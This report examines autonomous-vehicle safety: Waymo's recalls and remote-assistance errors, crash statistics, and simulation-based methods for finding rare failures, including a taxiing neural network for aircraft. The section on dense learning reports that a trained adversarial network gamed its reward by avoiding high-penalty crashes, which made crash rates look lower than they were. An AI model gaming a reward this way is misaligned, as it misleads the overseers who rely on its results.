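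The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service. It believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

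By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 passes, five of them in the previous eight weeks. That is about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, when few school buses run, so the drop is only weak evidence that the fix helped.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later passes involved remote assistance, in which a person in a distant office gives a driverless car information or advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on a street with two through lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

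While the Waymo car waited, three other vehicles overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then overtook the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

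The car was already responding correctly when it requested help, and it would have committed no violation if it had waited for the arms to retract despite the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account leaves out what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer and how often assistants get such questions wrong. The incident therefore does not show that the November fix failed, although it does show that a car can be uncertain whether a bus's signals are active even in clear weather and daylight.

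### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December the Austin school district offered Waymo the use of its buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, said two or three more violations followed. He also said some Waymo cars had not stopped for buses at all, which does not match the behaviour described in the recall filing.

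Accounts differ on what the session was for. School Transportation News describes it as software testing. The title of a *Wired* article that Koopman cites calls it an attempt to help train the cars. Waymo called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing the results, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

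If Waymo did use the recordings for training, two or three passes soon afterwards would be weak evidence of whether the training worked, because the company would have needed time to label the data, retrain, test the new software and deploy it. Recordings from a parking lot are also limited as training data. They can show how different buses' lights and arms look, but they probably contain few of the moving cars and hurrying children around a real stop.

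### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the school bus fix was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that followed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the totals confidential.

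The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the updated software had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 50. Most would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Growth in Waymo's mileage would make the drop per mile even larger. The actual rate may not have fallen at all, but NHTSA's statement does establish that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update.

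Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to record the pass and issue the ticket. The public counts also differ. The Austin district documented 19 violations by November 2025, Waymo's recall filing mentions 12 related citations, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the district. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding of fault. NHTSA had published no conclusion by mid-November.

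### A flooded road and closed freeways

The flood recall began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation software, produced from March 2022 onwards. Unlike the school bus fault, the flood fault apparently did not come from a recent update.

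Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. The temporary restrictions reduce how often cars encounter floods but do not change how the cars respond to them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in the freeway recall. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

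Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 29 June. The software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a zone. The 13 events may not be all of them, because the filing also mentions "other events" without describing them.

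Five cars failed on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Human drivers also miss signs, but one driver's mistake does little to predict the next driver's. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake for as long as the situation lasts, so a construction zone that would be a rare event for any one car can cause a cluster of failures in a fleet.

### Recognition and priorities

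A car that fails to recognise something needs better perception, but if it recognises the thing and still responds badly, its software needs to choose actions differently.

| Event | Recognition | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, recall 25E084 | The car slowed or stopped for the bus | After wrongly determining that it was in the way, the software ranked moving above waiting |
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Waymo says the car could not see the lights or sign | The car stopped, then drove around the bus |
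| Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car was unsure about the signals, and a person misidentified them | The car followed the wrong answer |
| Flooded road | The car detected the water | The car slowed when it should have stopped |
| Phoenix freeway ramps, six events | The cars did not recognise the closure signs | – |
| Bay Area freeways, seven events | The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone | The software may have put avoiding other hazards first |

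Waymo used "and/or" in describing the Bay Area events, so either error or both could have been involved. The flood filing describes the wrong response but does not name a goal that competed with stopping. A plausible one is avoiding a rear-end collision after stopping on a fast road.

The field headed "Description of the cause" is blank in all three filings, and none mentions training data, so blaming over-fitting or a gap in the training data would be a guess. It is also unclear from the filings which of the faulty parts were learned, although developers commonly use learned components for prediction. The school bus fault resembles a badly weighted reward, because the system gave too much priority to one legitimate goal over another, but engineers may have written that priority by hand.

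### Koopman's case for remote assistants

Koopman would call all of these failures edge cases. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. He argues that if a car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition encountered an edge case.

Under this definition, a company can't dismiss a failure as a freak event. School buses are common, but a car that handles them badly still needs fixing. The definition is less useful for diagnosis, because it treats every mistake as a training problem before anybody has looked for the cause. The recall filing describes a clash between two functions, and more recordings of school buses might not have changed which function took priority. Koopman acknowledges that some people will object to the definition, but he thinks their objections are really about whether better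 training is possible.

He starts by arguing that developers cannot collect every situation in the heavy tail of rare ones, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. A stop sign on a school bus means "stay stopped" when it is extended and nothing when it is folded back. The meaning of a crossing guard's paddle also depends on whether the guard is holding it up or down by their side. Local habits add more cases. In Pittsburgh, students run across a busy road from public buses if they arrive a few minutes before their university classes start. Generated training data may cover some of these combinations, but he expects that it will not be enough.

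He adds that retraining on a known case may not work, citing the Austin session, and speculates that end-to-end learning is to blame. The public evidence on Austin does not show whether Waymo retrained on the data, whether the responsible component was end-to-end, or how many of the later passes resulted from a person's answer, as on 12 January. The freeway recall provides some support for his broader worry, because seven cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area after Waymo had improved its response to closures in Phoenix. But that first remedy was operational, and the filing does not mention retraining.

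Koopman concludes that robotaxi companies have in practice already given up on training for everything, because they rely on remote assistants. He considers assistants essential for general robotaxi service today and expects this to remain true for a long time. In his view a robotaxi is a hybrid, in which the computer does most of the driving and a person supplies common sense when the computer is unsure. He argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

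- The car must know when to ask. Learned components tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for, so this is a hard technical problem.
- The assistant must understand the scene, including events that led up to it, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds.
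- The company must keep assistants' mistakes to an acceptable level, because the car often has no way to catch them.

On 12 January the car met the first condition. The assistant's mistake was a failure of the fourth, although the second or third may explain why it happened. The third condition failed in San Francisco in 2023, when remote staff connected to the Cruise robotaxi only after it had begun dragging the pedestrian.

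A simple formula shows how much the assistants' accuracy matters. Suppose a fleet meets N stopped school buses. In a share u of these encounters the car makes a mistake without asking for help, and in a share a it asks. Assistants wrongly tell the car to proceed in a share h of the cases they see. Then

expected illegal passes = N × (u + a × h)

In an invented example with 100,000 encounters, the car makes a mistake without asking for help in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. It asks for help in 2% of encounters, and assistants answer 1% of those requests wrongly. The car's own mistakes would then lead to 10 passes and the assistants' to 20. Halving the assistants' error rate would prevent 10 passes, as many as eliminating the car's own mistakes. Making the car ask more often may reduce its own mistakes, but it also gives assistants more chances to err.

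The formula treats each request as independent, an assumption that may fail when help matters most. Koopman warns that a power cut could confuse many cars at once and overwhelm the assistants. He recommends planning for such surges and for hurricanes and earthquakes that a company has not yet faced.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has responded to criticism over the school buses by pointing to its safety record. Its latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

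Those numbers imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. For serious crashes, Waymo's safety page gives a difference of 55, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. The second comparison is less precise because it involves far fewer crashes, but the difference is still large. The counts include crashes regardless of fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall. Its rate was higher than that of human drivers only in Austin. Waymo didn't open its service to the public there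 until 2025, so the Austin result presumably comes from relatively few miles.

Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on the analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

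*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This method does not need mileage data, but it cannot measure how often either group crashes. The paper's results are consistent with an earlier study, covering 56.7 million miles, which found that Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

These comparisons cover only the roads Waymo has chosen, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have questioned how far the results extend beyond pre-mapped urban roads. Deaths are also hard to compare because, at the average US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's 270 million miles.

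### A good average with a recurring failure

The crash record does not answer the school district's complaint, because an illegal pass that injures nobody never appears in it. The overall injury rate is a sum over situations:

injuries per mile = Σ (encounters per mile × chance of injury in each encounter)

If a fleet illegally passed 100 school buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injured a child, the passes would cause an expected 0.1 injuries a year. Even ten times as many passes would barely change the fleet's injury total, and better driving at intersections could easily outweigh the increase. A company can therefore prevent hundreds of injuries overall while exposing children at bus stops to a danger it knows about and could reduce.

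Waymo's rate of illegally passing school buses can fairly be compared with that of human drivers. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, about 0.8% of the weekly total. If they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic around school buses, they passed buses illegally more often than the average vehicle.

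They probably made up much less. NHTSA put Waymo's total driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. If a tenth of that was in Austin, and the city's million or so residents each drove 150 miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 0.13% of the miles and passed school buses about six times as often per mile as human drivers. This estimate is rough because robotaxis may drive at different times and on different streets than human drivers do. On the same assumptions, the five later passes would still put Waymo above the human rate, but five is too few to be confident of that.

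Waymo's own data could show whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo's answer is not public. Dividing illegal passes by encounters, before and after the update, would measure its effect much better than counting citations.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, five times its current number. If the failure rate per mile stayed the same, five times as much driving would produce five times as many illegal passes. Koopman's remark that "getting lucky doesn't scale" makes the same point about near misses.

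### Who noticed first

In the first known case of the school bus fault, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, without receiving a citation. Waymo found the case through field monitoring, which means examining data from cars in service for signs of trouble, but recognised it as the first known example only after its engineers had investigated the rise in passes.

The Atlanta incident happened on the same day. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA learned of it from the press, after the television station WXIA aired a video. It may be the event described in Waymo's filing, but the descriptions differ, because according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Atlanta car initially stopped. When the agency opened its investigation on 17 October, it had that one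 incident on record, but it considered earlier ones highly likely because of the fleet's mileage.

Cameras on Austin's school buses detected the passes. The district had installed the cameras on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. The videos led to citations, and the district's letter of 20 November brought the pattern to NHTSA's attention. NHTSA asked Waymo about a recall on 24 November, 16 days before the company filed one.

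School bus cameras do not depend on what the car detected, so they can catch violations that a company's own monitoring may miss, though only in districts that have installed them. If a car never recognises an extended stop arm, a search of its logs for "passed an extended stop arm" may not find the event. Waymo has not published how its monitoring works, so outsiders cannot tell how serious this weakness is.

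The public record has less detail on the other recalls. Waymo does not explain how it learned of the flooded road, but it restricted service the same day. Its safety committee began reviewing the 11 April event in Phoenix on 20 April, the day after five more cars made the same mistake. The committee met the day after the Bay Area events.

NHTSA learns of crashes more reliably than illegal passes because a standing federal order requires companies to report crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day. An illegal pass without a collision may fall outside that order, so NHTSA may depend on the company, camera footage or a witness to learn of it. Koopman urges companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story. In Phoenix, five cars repeated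 a mistake that another car had made eight days earlier. Following Koopman's advice would have meant acting on the first car's mistake.

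## Searching for rare crashes in simulation

Waymo found its school bus, flood and freeway faults only after its cars had made mistakes on public roads. Developers can look for such faults earlier by running the driving software in a simulator and training a second program to make the simulated car crash. Road testing alone is not enough, because deaths are so rare that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it causes no more of them than human drivers do. A search directed by the second program can cut the number of tests a thousandfold or more, but it covers only situations the simulator can produce.

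### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, start from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For a clean record to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than that, this probability has to fall to 5%:

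(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

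The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By its figures, there are about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, which would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 300 million miles. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

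Waymo's fleet has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but this took years and the software kept changing. Strictly, the mileage count should restart with each new version. For example, miles driven before the release that caused the school bus fault could not have revealed that fault.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made simulated crashes much more common by changing the traffic around the car under test. The surrounding cars mostly drive the way people did in two large sets of recordings from Michigan, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in close. A technique called importance sampling then converts the inflated crash count into a rate for ordinary traffic.

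Let x stand for everything the surrounding cars do in one test. It has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the altered traffic. Let c(x) be 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. After n tests in altered traffic,

crash rate ≈ [c(x₁) × P(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) × P(xₙ)/q(xₙ)] / n

The correction is exact on average. A situation x occurs in the simulation with probability q(x) and is weighted by P(x)/q(x). The product of the two is P(x), the probability of x in ordinary traffic.

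Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips. If the altered traffic includes a cut-in on half of all trips, 1,000 simulated trips will contain about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is one in 100,000. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary traffic would take about five million trips, 5,000 times as many.

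The estimate will be too low if q(x) is zero for something that does cause crashes. For example, if the car also crashes when a lorry ahead sheds its load, but the altered traffic contains no such lorries, the estimate will leave out those crashes and the error won't be visible in the results.

Long tests cause a different problem, because the weight is the product of one ratio for each choice the simulator has altered. Twenty ratios of 0.5 multiply to about one in a million. Most crashes would then barely affect the estimate, and a few with large weights would dominate it. Feng's team therefore alters few choices. At each moment the simulator picks the car best placed to cause a crash, and a neural network outputs only the probability that this car makes its dangerous move, while every other car drives normally.

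### Learning only from the moments that matter

The network has to learn when a dangerous move is worth making, and ordinary reinforcement learning teaches this poorly. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*. Training estimates how to adjust a network's weights by averaging over many recorded moments. If only one moment in a million is relevant to a crash, the other 999,999 add only random noise, which can drown out the useful signal.

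The remedy, dense learning, drops every moment when the surrounding cars' actions can't affect the chance of a crash. This doesn't change the average. If a share ρ of the moments remains, and the noise is about the same in all of them, the variance of the estimate falls to at most ρ times its former value. The remaining moments must include near misses as well as crashes, because a policy can learn from both.

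Feng and colleagues compared dense learning with ordinary reinforcement learning on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. Dense learning discarded 99.3% of the moments and learned to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all of them and never made progress.

For the real task, estimating a crash rate, the reward is

reward = −c(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × [P(x)/q_b(x)]

where q is the traffic that the network would now produce and q_b is the traffic that generated the training data. A test without a crash earns zero. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely in ordinary traffic but that the network makes rare, so training should push the network to produce plausible crashes more often.

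If the network generates its own training data, it can hack this reward by never producing the kinds of crash that carry large penalties. This happened when the team tried it. The simulated crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the car's true crash rate was too low. The team prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the chosen car makes its dangerous move 1% of the time.

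### A real car among virtual ones

The team then drove a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) and the other was Mcity, a purpose-built set of urban streets. The surrounding cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

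| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Lincoln on the ACM highway loop | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Lincoln at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The team summarises these results as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the two ends of that range come from different traffic models. With the detailed model, the track tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the team used a simplified model instead. The speed-up of about 2,000 times, which comes from the detailed model, is therefore the better guide to how the method performs in realistic traffic.

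The team also calls its estimates unbiased, which means they match, on average, the crash rate in the *simulated* ordinary traffic. If the model of ordinary drivers is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and running more tests will not correct it.

### The likeliest way to fail

Adaptive stress testing searches for individual failures instead of estimating a crash rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

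The searching agent controls the disturbances, which in this case were the pilots' own manoeuvres whenever they were not following an instruction. It needs no access to the inner workings of the system under test. Its reward has three parts:

- At every step, it receives log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus R.
- If the run ends safely, it loses d, the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

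The first part of the reward is needed because almost any system can be made to fail. As Lee's team points out, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane too late for it to react. An agent rewarded only for crashes would keep returning examples like this, which developers could not use. The first part adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their product, so the agent scores highest when it finds the most probable path to a failure.

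Suppose an agent testing a car can cause a crash in two ways. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard just as a sensor reading arrives late, which has a probability of one in 10,000. In the second, an oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, which has a probability of one in a billion. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −20.7. Adding them to a bonus of 100 for each crash gives scores of 90.8 and 79.3, so the agent favors the first. Without the logarithms, both crashes would score 100.

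The bonus also has to be large enough. Without a bonus, the likelier crash scores −9.2, while an ordinary drive that misses everything by 5 metres scores about −5, so the agent would learn to avoid crashes.

The agent found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Lee's team started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a conflict, so these are not real-world failure rates. When the agent found no near collision, the team could not tell whether none existed or the search had missed one.

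One failure the search found involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds failures engineers care about.

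Many of the other failures needed unlikely behaviour, such as a pilot who first flew hard against the instruction. The penalty for improbable events is accurate only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. ACAS X gives pilots an early alert about nearby traffic, but the simulator left out the effect of this alert, so it overestimated the already low probability of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft.

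A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor, TCAS. Lee and colleagues suggest using the variant to compare a new software version with the previous one.

### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. The ACAS X simulator gave the system perfect sensor readings, and its simulated pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the agent could not find a collision caused by a faulty reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. Feng's simulator varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout. Because the Lincoln received the other cars' positions by radio, it could not misidentify an object the way Uber's software did in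 Tempe.

Feng's team suggests extending a simulator to include weather and other conditions, using large amounts of recorded data. This helps least with the rarest conditions, because there are few recordings of them.

Self-driving car companies have turned to generative world models, neural networks that produce video or other sensor data for a scene and update it as the car moves. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

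Engineers can type a description of the scene they want, rearrange the road and traffic, or have the car take a different route through a recorded drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

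This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Someone still has to request the elephant or write a program to generate such requests. Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling also require the probability of each situation, which a convincing video of a lion in the road does not provide. The accuracy of the generated data is also hard to check for the rare scenes that make it valuable, because there may be no real lidar recording of a lion to compare it with. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of this accuracy. The National Academies list training on simulated data as a cause of distribution shift, so a component that learns to handle generated floods may still mishandle real ones.

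Generating a scene also does not ensure that the car responds to it correctly. Waymo published its simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, about ten weeks before one of its cars drove into floodwater, which led to a recall. An article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), uses Waymo's recalls to argue that no model can list every rare situation, because familiar scenes recombine with new speeds, traffic and temporary signs. It recommends that developers put more effort into turning each real failure into new training and test scenes.

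Other companies are working on similar tools. Dobler (2026), in *BirdDreams*, describes a world model from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST in which the traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres. 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) reports that Baidu's driverless cars can cover 100,000 kilometres a day in a virtual city generated by AI. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take about 12 years, so even in simulation it matters which miles developers choose.

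### From simulated crashes to real ones

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises the opposite worry, that the failures a search finds in simulation may never happen in the real world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked this by repeating simulated tests on a track. They used another Lincoln MKZ, this time running Baidu's open-source Apollo software, and a detailed digital copy of part of the GoMentum Station test site in California.

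In one simulation study, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the pause lasted. They ran 1,294 versions and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the runs were unsafe. These runs followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

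The team then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

If the simulator had no predictive value, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time. That figure treats the runs as independent, although many were repeats of the same version, and the experiment covers only one scenario and one car. Still, it is good evidence that engineers can use simulation to choose which tests are worth running. That choice matters a lot on a track, because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

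The simulator was much less reliable about details. In the one run that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In five track runs of another version, the car's closest distance to the dummy was between 3 and 14 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. But when the team fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator, the simulated car still took a noticeably different path from the real one. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

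The recordings also showed why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planner kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo's perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. This could not have happened in Feng's track tests, because the car received every position by radio.

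## An aircraft that taxis by camera and its monitor for unfamiliar images

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to it. In about 4,000 simulated runs under varied light and weather, one version brought the aircraft to the centreline and kept it there only 55% of the time. Several teams have built runtime monitors, including out-of-distribution detectors, to catch such failures. These monitors react to fog and evening light, but they can raise many false alarms. A 2022 theorem shows that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general.

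### From the wing camera to the steering

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing. Nearly all the published tests took place in the flight simulator X-Plane. Researchers have used several different networks for the task. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies one that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Researchers at Stanford shrank the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that they could use a much smaller network, which is easier to analyse.

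For each image, the network outputs the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A hand-written controller turns these into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this controller:

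steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 2 metres to one side and pointing 5 degrees further away steers back by about 3.7 degrees.

The controller has no other information, so it acts on the network's errors. If the network estimates every heading 5 degrees too high, the aircraft drives straight only where the two terms cancel, 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 or about 3 metres from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres.

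### Early light, shadows and a crossing runway

The small network did well under favourable conditions. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports 400 runs between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centre on average and never much more than a metre away.

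In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a larger network at times of day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., with six cloud types and varying rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it, and had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

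The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines, the aircraft veered off completely. On clear afternoons the aircraft's shadow moved across the image and performance fluctuated, but the fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded, so the controller was not at fault.

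Retraining on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions, fixed much of this:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread mix | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The improvement suggests that gaps in the training data caused many of the original failures. But the last network did worse than the other retrained ones on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team gave the network trained on the random mix further training with added images of the crossing. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, which resembles the "unlearning" that Mallozzi and colleagues warned about.

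Păsăreanu's team also found that their network was less accurate far from the centreline. On 11,108 images from Boeing, its average errors were 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. When the team sorted the distances into five ranges, the network chose the right range for 84% of images taken near the centreline but for only 25% and 36% in the two outermost ranges. The team attributes this to the training images, which came mainly from an aircraft following the centreline. Recordings of good driving similarly contain too few examples of recovery.

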